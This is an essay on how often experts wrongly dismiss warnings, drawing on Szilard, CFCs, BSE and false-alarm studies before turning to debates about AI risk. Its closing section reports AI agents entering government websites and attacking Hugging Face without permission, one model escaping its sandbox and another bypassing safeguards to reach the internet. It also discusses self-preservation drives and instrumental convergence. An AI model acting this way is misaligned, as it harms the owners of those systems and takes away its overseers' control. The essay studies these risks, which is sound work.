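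Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech and thought of a way round the problem. Physicists had discovered the neutron the year before. If a neutron could make an atom release energy and two more neutrons, those two could set off two more atoms, then four, then eight. Eighty doublings would involve about a million billion billion atoms, roughly the number in a pound of uranium. The first chain reaction of this kind took place on 2 December 1942, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, and the first atomic bombs exploded in 1945.

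### What one correct warning can prove

Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, defends Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power, which is usually told as the story of a great scientist who scoffed and a lesser-known one who proved him wrong. Rutherford was discussing experiments that used a new accelerator to fire protons at atoms. They used far more energy than they released, and he was right that nobody would ever run a power station that way. The historian John Jenkin, whom the post cites, thinks Rutherford suspected that neutrons might succeed where protons failed, and played the idea down in public to delay a terrible weapon. If so, his public dismissal is weak evidence of what he believed.

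Szilard's memory of the discovery varied. According to the BBC's *A Point of View*, in one account he had the idea as soon as he read the report, and in another he first fretted for weeks in his hotel room.

Leo Szilard foresaw nuclear weapons long before most physicists. But in 1933 he could not name an element that would sustain the chain reaction he had in mind, and nobody discovered that uranium atoms could split until December 1938. A physicist in 1934 would have had good reasons to give his idea a low probability.

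Szilard was right but not very effective. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises a case study that Grace wrote for the institute. She found that Szilard secretly patented the chain reaction in 1934, but that the patent neither kept the idea secret nor brought it to the military's attention. He later persuaded many physicists to withhold sensitive results. This largely ended when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie insisted on publishing a paper, which prompted several governments to start weapons programmes. Grace thinks Szilard probably slowed the German project, though it fell far behind the American one for other reasons.

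*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a later exchange that is more useful for judging dismissals. The physicist Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi about chain reactions on Szilard's behalf, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!" When Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said there was a remote possibility, which he put at 10% when Rabi asked how remote. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it. Without those follow-up questions, Szilard might have thought Fermi considered the idea impossible.

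One correct warning proves that a leading expert can be wrong, so a dismissal by someone as eminent as Rutherford does not settle a question, but a single case cannot show how often such experts are wrong. Szilard had read *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel in which H. G. Wells described atomic bombs. Wells also described a Martian invasion and a man who made himself invisible, but people don't retell those stories as warnings that scientists ignored, because they never came true.

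### How ignored dangers fill books

Suppose people issue 1,000 warnings over a century, 50 of them true, and experts dismiss 90% of the true warnings and 90% of the false ones.

| | True warnings | False warnings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experts dismiss** | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| **Experts heed** | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 900 warnings that experts dismissed, 45, or 5%, were true. A history of only those 45 could be accurate and still leave readers thinking that dismissed warnings are usually true. The other 855 make dull reading, because experts doubted that something would happen and it didn't.

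Another historian could write a book twice as long about the 95 false warnings that experts heeded. Her readers might conclude that experts panic too easily, but both books would describe the same experts, who cannot tell true warnings from false ones at all.

Suppose instead that the experts are much better judges, and dismiss 40% of the true warnings and 96% of the false ones. They still dismiss 20 true warnings, enough to fill a book. Someone who read only that book would not learn that the experts also heeded 30 true warnings and correctly dismissed 912 false ones. To judge the experts, we need to know how many true warnings and how many false warnings they heeded and dismissed.

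Ignoring dismissed warnings may be a mistake even if only 5% of them are true. In the earlier example, a false alarm loses 1 unit and a wrongful dismissal loses 99. Taking precautions against all 900 dismissed dangers would waste 855 units on the false warnings and prevent a loss of 45 × 99 = 4,455 units from the true ones. If a wrongful dismissal lost only 9 units, the precautions would save 405, less than half of what they wasted.

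### Unlucky or unreasonable

Even a historian who found every case would have trouble judging the people involved, because of hindsight bias. People who know what happened tend to think it was more predictable than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments in which people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told different groups that it had ended in different ways, then asked how likely each ending had been. People tended to give a higher probability to the ending they had heard, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

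Knowing the outcome can make bad luck look like negligence. Suppose a precaution is worth taking if the chance of a danger is above 10%, and the evidence available at the time supports an estimate of 5%. An official reasonably does nothing, and the danger turns out to be real. A reviewer who knows this may look at the same evidence, think it supported an estimate of 20%, and call the official reckless.

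The European Environment Agency, an EU body that provides information on the environment, tried to keep hindsight out of a collection of case studies it published in 2001. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that the agency asked authors to judge past decisions in the "spirit of the times". The request was sensible, though Fischhoff's participants had trouble following a similar one.

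### The review of 88 alleged false alarms

All the case studies in the agency's 2001 collection covered warnings that had been wrongly dismissed. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precautions, but found none they considered suitable. According to edie, possible subjects for later study included the millennium bug, a fault that people feared would make computers fail when the year 2000 began. Programmers spent years fixing it and little went wrong, which could mean that the fixes worked or that the danger was exaggerated.

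The introduction to the European Environment Agency's second collection, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), explains that the editors chose topics with help from advisers, including members of an academy devoted to occupational and environmental health, and looked for authors who had already studied each case extensively. This is a good way to get detailed histories but a poor way to estimate how often warnings are true, since someone who has spent years studying a danger is unlikely to think it imaginary.

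This time the agency included a chapter on false alarms. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched for cases in which critics said that governments had overreacted to a health or environmental risk. They used search terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases, most of them from four publications. Their list cites one of the four, a catalogue of "unfounded health scares" from the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, for 27 of the cases.

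Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a regulatory false positive if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67–95%) that the activity did not pose that risk. They relied on reviews by international bodies where they could, then on national reviews, then on journal articles. The table shows how they classified the 88 cases.

| Category | Why a case belonged in it | Example | Cases |
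|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | There was a hazard, and people or the environment were exposed to it | Acid rain | 28 |
| "The jury is still out" | The hazard or exposure was uncertain, or scientists disputed the evidence | Mobile phones | 32 |
| Unregulated alarm | No regulator acted | The MMR vaccine and autism | 11 |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | Critics overlooked other harms from the same source | Nuclear power | 7 |
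| Risk-risk trade-off | Reducing one risk could increase another | Nitrites in cured meat | 6 |
| False positive | Regulators acted against a risk that was not real | Saccharin | 4 |

The first of the four false positives was the 1976 swine flu programme. The second was the American decision in 1977 to put warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that caused bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that does not seem to operate in people. In the third, the US government had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 because it expected a fungus to destroy much of the crop, as had happened in 1970. The fourth was American regulators' long reluctance to approve radiation for killing germs in food.

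Hansen and Tickner think most of these decisions were reasonable when officials made them. Nobody could have known in 1977, for example, that saccharin's effect was specific to rats. They conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, and that fear of false positives should not prevent justified precautions. A sympathetic review in Irish Environment also takes the four cases as evidence that false alarms are rare.

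### Why 4 in 88 is not an error rate

Suppose 88 prisoners appeal against their convictions, and a court clears four and postpones a decision on 32. We couldn't conclude that courts convict the innocent in about 5% of all trials, because most prisoners never appealed. We also couldn't conclude that the other 84 are guilty, because 32 of them are still waiting for a decision.

Hansen and Tickner started with critics' complaints, so their list leaves out warnings that hardly anyone disputes, such as the one about thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. This could make false alarms look more common than they are. The list also leaves out false alarms that everyone forgot, which could have the opposite effect. Without a count of all warnings, nobody can say which effect is larger.

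Even the figures for the 88 cases are uncertain, because some cases are unresolved. Hansen and Tickner judged the danger real in 28 cases and found four false positives, so false positives made up 4 of 32, or 12.5%. If all 32 cases they classed as "the jury is still out" also proved to be false positives, the share would be 36 of 64, or 56%.

The evidence on some of those cases has become clearer since 2013. Hansen and Tickner thought scientists did not yet know enough about long-term use of mobile phones. A 2024 review by Ken Karipidis and colleagues, commissioned by the World Health Organization, found moderate-certainty evidence that mobile phones do not increase the risk of brain cancer. That supports the critics who had called the risk a scare, although a case counts as a false positive only if regulators also acted on it.

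The definition excludes other warnings that were clearly false alarms in the sense used here. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and his co-authors suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism in a study of 12 children. Large studies found no link, but fewer British parents vaccinated their children for a time. Hansen and Tickner do not count this as a false positive because they were studying how often governments overreact, and health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. An estimate of how often warnings are wrong should include it.

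In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) criticised an earlier version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). He welcomed the attempt to measure how often precaution goes wrong, but argued that the researchers called many highly uncertain risks "real". He said they sometimes did so because a company had contaminated its own product, because nobody knew of a safe level of exposure, or because regulators had assumed the worst in their calculations. He also thought they treated statistical associations as proof of cause. He wrote that such criteria could classify a nonexistent danger as real, which might explain why they found so few false positives.

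Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but they are confident that genuine false positives are few. The review is stronger evidence about the reliability of the critics than about the reliability of warnings. Even if half of the 28 "real" verdicts were mistaken, critics would still have described 14 real dangers as false alarms. One of the 28 cases was damage to the ozone layer, and the review cites a 1994 book that dismissed it.

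### Thirty-one warnings from the 1950s and 1960s

The sociologist Allan Mazur used a better starting point, the 45 case studies of public alarm over technology that Edward Lawless published in 1977. Lawless did not know how many of the alarms would turn out to be true. For *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Mazur took 31 of these warnings from 1948–1971 and judged them again with 30 to 50 years of hindsight. Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* lists asbestos, thalidomide, X-rays and cyclamates, a type of artificial sweetener, among the subjects.

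*True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in the magazine *Resources*, reports that Mazur judged 18 of the 31 warnings (58%) true and the other 13 false. He then coded who had first raised each alarm, what biases its supporters had and how the press had covered it, to see whether true warnings had looked different from false ones from the start.

He found that they usually had. Warnings that reached the press through ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. Warnings also tended to be true more often when the news was not already full of other health scares. They were equally likely to be true however much publicity they received, and whether or not journalists or campaigners had hyped them.

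With only 31 cases, changing a few judgements could change these results a good deal. Suppose 12 of 15 warnings from scientific institutions were true (80%), compared with 6 of the other 16 (38%). If another judge reversed two verdicts in each group, the totals could become 10 of 15 (67%) and 8 of 16 (50%).

Researchers disagree about which warnings were false alarms. Hansen and Tickner cite Mazur's book for seven of the alleged false alarms on their list, but they classified none of the seven as a false positive. They called two of them real risks (mercury in fish and the flavouring monosodium glutamate) and put the other five into four different categories, partly because no regulator had acted on some of them.

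Mazur's 58% also covers only controversies large enough for Lawless to write about, so it is not the share of all warnings that were true. It leaves out thousands of minor worries that never became controversies. The comparison between sources could still hold if Lawless was equally likely to include true and false warnings from each group. It would be misleading if he included scientists' warnings mainly when they had evidence behind them, but campaigners' warnings whenever they got a lot of publicity.

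Mazur's finding is of limited help in judging speculative risks. A laboratory that reports that a chemical causes tumours in rats has tested something that exists. A biologist there who warns about an organism nobody has made may have excellent credentials but no comparable result. Rachel Carson, who warned about the insecticide DDT in 1962, was also an exception to the pattern. She had scientific training but wrote as a journalist and citizen, and her book came out soon after other health scares, yet her warning about wildlife was correct.

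### CFCs and the ozone layer

Large counts of cases leave out what people knew and how they argued. There are enough records to examine their knowledge and arguments in two famous cases, where people dismissed dangers to the ozone layer and dangers from mad cow disease. These cases are famous because the dismissals were wrong, so they cannot show how often dismissals are wrong.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are nonflammable, barely toxic gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock detected a CFC in the air over the Atlantic, and in 1973 he and two colleagues wrote that such gases posed "no conceivable hazard". He later said he had meant they were not toxic.

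A year later, two chemists in California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs could deplete the ozone layer. Nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to another oxygen atom, and can then repeat the process thousands of times. With less ozone to absorb it, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause skin cancer.

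Lovelock was unlucky, since nobody had described this mechanism when he wrote. But he was also careless to write "no conceivable hazard", which claimed that nobody would ever think of one, when "no known hazard" would have been accurate.

DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, told Congress in 1974 that the link between CFCs and ozone loss was speculative, but promised to stop production if credible evidence showed a threat to health. Manufacturers also said that restrictions would eliminate jobs and damage important industries. This is a version of the argument from wasted resources, because replacing CFCs would have been a waste if they were harmless. Manufacturers said little about harm to research.

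DuPont was right in 1974 that nobody had observed any damage to the ozone layer. By 1976, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences had estimated that continued use of CFCs would eventually destroy about 7% of the layer, with a range of 2% to 20%. The committee thought the government could wait up to two years for better measurements before imposing restrictions. A short delay was therefore reasonable, but waiting until the damage was visible was much riskier, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades after their release.

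The cost of restricting CFCs depended on their use. Manufacturers could cheaply switch most spray cans to other propellants or replace them with pumps and roll-on deodorants, but they had no easy substitute for CFCs in refrigerators. Much weaker evidence could therefore justify restricting CFCs in spray cans than in refrigerators. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans but not in refrigerators.

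Later Academy reports estimated the eventual ozone loss at about 16% in 1979, 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984, and political interest faded as the estimates fell. In May 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over one of their stations had fallen by about a third. No model had predicted this, because the models left out chemical reactions on icy clouds above Antarctica. Critics had correctly called the models unreliable, but any who assumed that a better model would show less danger were wrong.

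In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut CFC production by half. In early March 1988 the head of DuPont still told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month an international panel reported that ozone had also declined over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The company had kept its 1974 promise, but it had waited for a standard of proof better suited to settling a scientific question than to deciding whether to keep making a gas that lasts for decades.

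Wrongly dismissing the warnings about CFCs could have done great harm. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cite a United Nations estimate that action on CFCs from 1987 avoids 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and the slides put the climate benefit of that action at about €2,150 billion over two decades.

### Mad cow disease in Britain

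In November 1986 British government vets identified a new brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE). A year later they had traced it to feed that contained the remains of other animals. The government banned such feed for cattle and sheep in July 1988 and asked a committee under the zoologist Richard Southwood to consider whether people were in danger.

The committee reported in February 1989 that BSE was "most unlikely" to affect human health. It had little evidence apart from an analogy with scrapie, a similar disease that sheep had carried for more than 200 years, apparently without infecting anyone. The committee added that the implications would be "extremely serious" if it was wrong. Even a low probability of such a large loss was a reason to take cheap precautions. That November the government banned cattle brains, spinal cords and some other organs from human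 food in England and Wales.

Officials then began to sound more certain than Southwood. In May 1990 vets announced that a pet cat had died of a similar disease. Cats were not known to catch scrapie, so the case weakened the analogy the committee had relied on. People bought less beef. The government's chief medical officer said everyone could eat it safely, and the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras.

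The microbiologist Richard Lacey, who wanted farmers to slaughter every herd infected with BSE, was ridiculed. A parliamentary committee accused him of mixing science with science fiction. His warning was dismissed partly because it seemed embarrassing to take seriously and partly because ministers feared that public alarm would ruin the beef trade.

In March 1996 the government announced that ten young people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain illness, and that the most likely cause was exposure to BSE before the 1989 ban. The disease has since killed 178 people in Britain. The European Union banned exports of British beef, and farmers slaughtered millions of cattle.

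A public inquiry led by the judge Nicholas Phillips reported in 2000 that the government had not lied about BSE. Ministers had believed the risk to people was remote and had worried about an alarmist overreaction. Phillips thought most of the precautions were sensible, though some came late. He considered the campaign of reassurance a mistake. He also found that people had enforced the precautions less strictly because many believed BSE could not harm humans. Slaughterhouses, for example, did not always remove the whole spinal cord.

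Southwood's committee was more unlucky than unreasonable. It relied on a poor analogy, but few better ones were available, and it said what would follow if it was wrong. The public assurances of 1990 were unreasonable, because officials turned "most unlikely" into "safe" just after learning about the cat. Their concern about costs was legitimate, but they could have addressed it by saying that the risk seemed small and that the ban on offal was meant to reduce it further. Because the victims probably caught the disease before the ban, those assurances may have caused few of the deaths.

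The people who warned about BSE were not entirely right either. Lacey had suggested that the country might lose a generation. As late as 2000, researchers estimated that the disease could eventually kill anywhere from dozens of people to 136,000. A warning can be right about the mechanism and wrong about the scale by a factor of several hundred, and a table that only marks warnings as true or false would not show this.

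BSE is also among the 88 alleged false alarms, because a critic had listed its link with the human disease as one. Hansen and Tickner put it in the category "the jury is still out", although by 1997 experiments on mice had given strong evidence that the same agent caused both diseases. Some of the 32 unresolved cases may therefore be correct warnings, and others may be false alarms.

### What a fair sample would need

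To measure how often experts wrongly dismiss dangers, a researcher would have to start with warnings, since starting with disasters would select the true ones and starting with complaints about scares would select the disputed ones. She might collect every warning about a new technology in certain scientific journals and parliamentary records between 1950 and 1990, and draw a random sample, which would consist mostly of forgotten warnings, before finding out what happened.

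The work should be split between two groups. One could read only what was available at the time and record how strong the evidence was, how likely the danger seemed, what a precaution would have cost and what experts said. To avoid hindsight bias, this group would have to work without knowing the outcome, which would be impossible for asbestos but fairly easy for a forgotten food additive. The other group could judge whether each danger was real. Two or more people should judge each case separately, so that readers can see how often the judges disagree.

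Some cases would remain undecided, and the researcher should report the results twice, once counting all of these cases as real dangers and once counting none. Dangers that governments guarded against would be especially hard to judge. Later experience sometimes helps. For example, scientists relaxed the precautions agreed at Asilomar, and no epidemic followed. For the millennium bug, the researcher could compare countries that spent a lot on repairs with countries that spent little.

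The sample would also have to be large. If 5% of warnings are true, a study the size of Mazur's would contain one or two true warnings, and a sample of 1,000 would contain about 50. If experts had dismissed 45 of those 50, their underlying rate of dismissing true warnings could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. A researcher still could not be sure that the experts did better than people who dismissed 90% of all warnings at random.

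Testing the three arguments would require a record of why experts dismissed each danger. Suppose 5% of all the warnings in a sample, dismissed or not, turned out to be true. Experts dismissed 300 of them on chemistry or other technical evidence, and 2% of those were true. They dismissed another 300 only because of cost, embarrassment or harm to research. If 5% of this second group were true, those dismissals would be no evidence about the danger. If only 2% were, the experts who complained about cost or embarrassment would probably have had unstated reasons for doubt, and their complaints would deserve some weight as evidence. Mazur coded who raised each alarm, and Hansen and Tickner coded what became of the danger, so neither study can be used to determine which case is closer to the truth.

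## The three arguments in the dispute over artificial intelligence

Computer scientists have been publishing reasons for dismissing the dangers of artificial intelligence for more than 70 years. Some of these reasons concern the danger itself, and others concern the effects of talking about it. In 1950 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, answered a list of objections to the idea that machines could think. One of them, as Yampolskiy recounts, was that the consequences would be too dreadful: "Let us hope and believe that they cannot do so." This objection appeals only to consequences, and Turing did not think it substantial enough to need refuting. Later experts seldom made the argument so openly, and more often argued that colleagues should avoid the subject.

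### The advice to keep quiet

Yampolskiy lists this advice under "Keep it Quiet". The people who gave it feared that public discussion of the risks would cost AI researchers their funding, lead to regulation and bring on another "AI winter", a period when funders lose interest. During earlier winters, the British government cut its support in the 1970s after a scathing report by the mathematician James Lighthill, and many American AI companies failed in the late 1980s when their products disappointed customers.

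Yampolskiy reports that some senior researchers worried about how a paper on deliberately malevolent AI would affect funding, so they contacted its authors privately. He doesn't name the researchers or give their side, so we can't tell whether they also doubted the danger.

Vemir Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy collect more examples in *AI Risk Skepticism – A Comprehensive Survey* (2023). Some writers feared that the public would turn against AI as it had turned against genetically modified crops. One suggested that experts play down the prospect of human-level AI to calm people. In 2017 IBM told the US Congress that the "real disaster" would be to abandon or inhibit AI before it reached its full potential.

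The earlier AI winters do not support the fear very well. Funders lost patience because machines did less than promised, and hardly anyone worried that they would become too capable. A better version of the argument is that if exaggerated warnings lead investors to expect superhuman machines soon, investors may leave when none arrive. But optimistic predictions from people selling AI carry the same risk, and the advice to keep quiet was not aimed at them.

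Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that silence would do the field more harm. If researchers spent years reassuring the public and something then went badly wrong, people might stop trusting all AI. The two cite nuclear power as an industry that lost much of its promise by neglecting its risks. They add that ignoring AI risk would prove more embarrassing than taking it too seriously, but this holds only if the danger is real or a serious accident is likely for some other reason.

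### Two panels and a joke about Mars

In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. It met at Asilomar, where biologists had discussed recombinant DNA in 1975. According to the passage Yampolskiy quotes, the panel was sceptical about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. It also favoured more research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and wanted experts to explain to outsiders why the extreme outcomes were unlikely.

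Reassuring the public was sensible if the panel was right about how likely the risks were. But its short published summary gave little of the reasoning, so outsiders had to take the conclusion largely on trust.

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a project based at Stanford University, published its first report in 2016. Its panel found no reason to think that AI was an imminent threat to humanity, partly because nobody had built a machine with lasting goals of its own or seemed likely to do so soon. The panel also warned that scaremongering could turn people against useful technology, and that regulation could stifle innovation or drive it abroad. These warnings concern C, the cost of a false alarm, so they could be right even if the panel was wrong about p, the probability of the danger.

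The best-known dismissal came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu. In 2015 he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He allowed that killer robots might exist in the far future, but he gave the danger low priority because he believed it was a long way off.

Stuart Russell replied that nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies were already spending heavily to make AI more capable. He thought a better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Russell was right that preparation has to start before superhuman AI arrives, but how long before depends on how far off it is. If it was 200 years off in 2015, most safety research done then would probably be useless by the time anyone needed it,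 but if it was 20 years off, it was a mistake to put the research off, as Ng's joke suggested.

In 2015, AI systems could label photographs and transcribe speech but could not hold a sensible conversation. An expert like Ng could reasonably expect slow progress, though it was harder to justify being sure of it.

### Objections about the danger itself

Yampolskiy sorts objections to AI risk into six groups and puts "Keep it Quiet" with the "biased" objections, separate from the technical ones. His groups don't quite match the distinction between discounting in belief and discounting in priority. For example, he lists under priorities the objection that there is no obvious path from today's AI to human-level AI, though this is a reason to think the danger is less likely to arrive soon.

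He also counts the claim that "most AI researchers are not worried" as biased, because scientists can't settle facts by voting. They can't, but agreement among experts is normally evidence, and its strength depends on whether they studied the question independently and felt free to say what they found.

The table sorts some of the objections he lists by what they would change if correct. As before, L is the loss from dismissing a real danger, and r is the chance that a study would let us avert it.

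| Objection | What it would change |
|---|---|
| Talk of the danger will cost the field its funding | C |
| Safety work slows careful developers, so careless ones win | C, and also L if a careless rival builds the dangerous system anyway |
| Nobody can do useful safety research until superhuman AI exists | r |
| Superhuman AI is centuries away | p for the near future, and when to start work |
| Current methods will not lead to human-level AI | p for the near future |
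| Machines will not seek power unless someone programs them to | p |

Yampolskiy quotes a version of the last objection from Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun said that evolution gave people the desire to control resources and influence others, and that there was no reason to build it into machines. He said engineers would have to be both extremely talented and extremely careless to make a robot that destroyed everything in its path to fetch a coffee. His critics answer that a machine with almost any goal would be more likely to achieve it if it stayed switched on and had more resources. They say it might therefore pursue both even if nobody programmed it to, a tendency researchers call instrumental convergence. Researchers can test this by watching what machines do.

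Doubts about current methods can also be tested. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy repeat a comparison between progress towards general AI and the first monkey to climb a tree, which was no nearer to landing on the Moon. A critic who holds this view can predict that current methods will never perform a particular task. AI systems have since done many of the tasks that critics named, which weakens the objection, though the critics may still be right about the rest.

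### Why experts disagree

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, or "P(doom)", range from below 1% (LeCun) to 99% (Yampolskiy). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 graduate students, academics and engineers who worked on AI. Participants rated nine statements, taken from objections that experts had raised in 42 earlier interviews, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives seven of the statements. Field used "AGI" to mean AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

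| Statement | Share who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
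| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found that answers clustered into two views, AI as a tool that people can control and AI as an agent that they may not be able to control. The main disagreement was therefore about what the machines will be like, which bears on p. The statement closest to the argument from harm to research got the least support, and its support was lowest among people in industry.

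Concerns about money and reputation may still be common. Participants rated whether safety work slows progress, not whether warnings do, and none of the nine statements mentioned embarrassment or lost funding. Believing in a danger also didn't always go with wanting to work on it. If the same people rated every statement, at least 19% agreed both that AGI was too far away to worry about and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

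Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. About 63% of participants had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and those who knew more about it were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was weak (−0.23, explaining about 5% of the variation), and the causation could run the other way, since people who find an idea silly seldom read about it. Field also had each participant read a short text, usually a warning about AI or other technology, and their opinions barely changed.

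Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more willing to reply. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship where he did the study.

In late 2025 a larger group of experts gave probabilities anonymously, which should reduce the fear of looking foolish. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 risks over three rounds. The experts read one another's reasons between rounds. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no new precautions. Their highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapon design.

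A catastrophe here meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, a threshold far below extinction that a financial crash could meet. These figures are averages of what people believe, and no track record supports them. Many of the experts also co-authored the report, so they presumably did not expect it to embarrass them.

### Money, standing and new laws

If warnings can start an AI winter, those of 2023 had a good chance of starting one. In March an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

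Investors still put money into AI companies. In March 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced that it was raising $40 billion. On 19 November 2026 its rival Anthropic, whose chief executive Dario Amodei had signed the extinction statement, sold shares to the public for the first time and raised $81.3 billion. That was more than three times the funding that all generative AI received in 2023. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes the sale as the largest initial public offering in history.

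The prediction that warnings would cause investment to collapse was therefore wrong, at least up to the end of 2026. But rising investment doesn't show that the warnings cost nothing. Suppose investors put $400 billion into AI in some year, twice as much as the year before, but would have put in $500 billion if nobody had mentioned extinction. The warnings would then have cost the field $100 billion. Measuring the loss requires knowing what investors would have done without the warnings, and nobody has found a good way to estimate that. Small companies or university laboratories could also lose funding while total investment grew.

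Warnings may even have attracted money, because a technology powerful enough to be dangerous also sounds profitable. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy mention the worry that Elon Musk's warnings sped up AI research by making more people interested in it. If so, warnings had the opposite effect from the one expected by people who advised keeping quiet, though someone who fears AI might then have a different reason to keep quiet.

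The field's scientific standing does not seem to have suffered. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most prominent people to warn about extinction, shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. The public may think less of the field. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese version of the same article, quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok as saying that society is mostly wary of the AI industry. People have other reasons to be wary, including worry about their jobs, so it is hard to say how much of the wariness comes from talk of extinction.

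The prediction about regulation was more accurate. In September 2025 California's governor, who had vetoed a stricter bill the year before, signed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the states have led the regulation of AI so far and that calls for new federal restrictions are growing. Whether this counts against the warnings depends on both the harm the rules prevent and the development they hold back.

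### The changing cost of speaking out

Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how it would affect the company. Later that month the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement. After that it was difficult to claim that only cranks believed AI could cause human extinction.

In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to let people raise concerns without retaliation. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. Until that spring, OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. By then, these people had more reason to worry about their jobs and savings than about ridicule.

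In September 2026 Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower progress in an essay entitled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. UA.News reports that his rival Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, backed it almost at once. Musk, another rival, also supported it. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, went further, resigning and accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives.

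People who warn about AI are now more likely to have their motives questioned than to be laughed at. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win rules that would protect it from competitors, a practice known as regulatory capture. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argues that a slowdown would suit the leading laboratories because each new model costs far more than the last. Tabarrok doubts the charge of capture. He says industries usually capture their regulators slowly and out of public view, and businesses lose influence once the public starts paying attention.

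A chief executive gives up very little by writing an essay, so an essay is weak evidence even of sincerity. Stopping work is a larger sacrifice. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports OpenAI's own claim that pausing the training and evaluation of its strongest models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

### Agents in places they should not have been

In 2026, AI agents, which carry out computer tasks with little supervision, got into real systems without permission. UA.News, citing Euronews, reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic entered government websites in the United States and Australia and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

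Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI temporarily stopped training its most advanced models in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a sealed computing environment. In September, OpenAI delayed training again after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and gained access to the internet.

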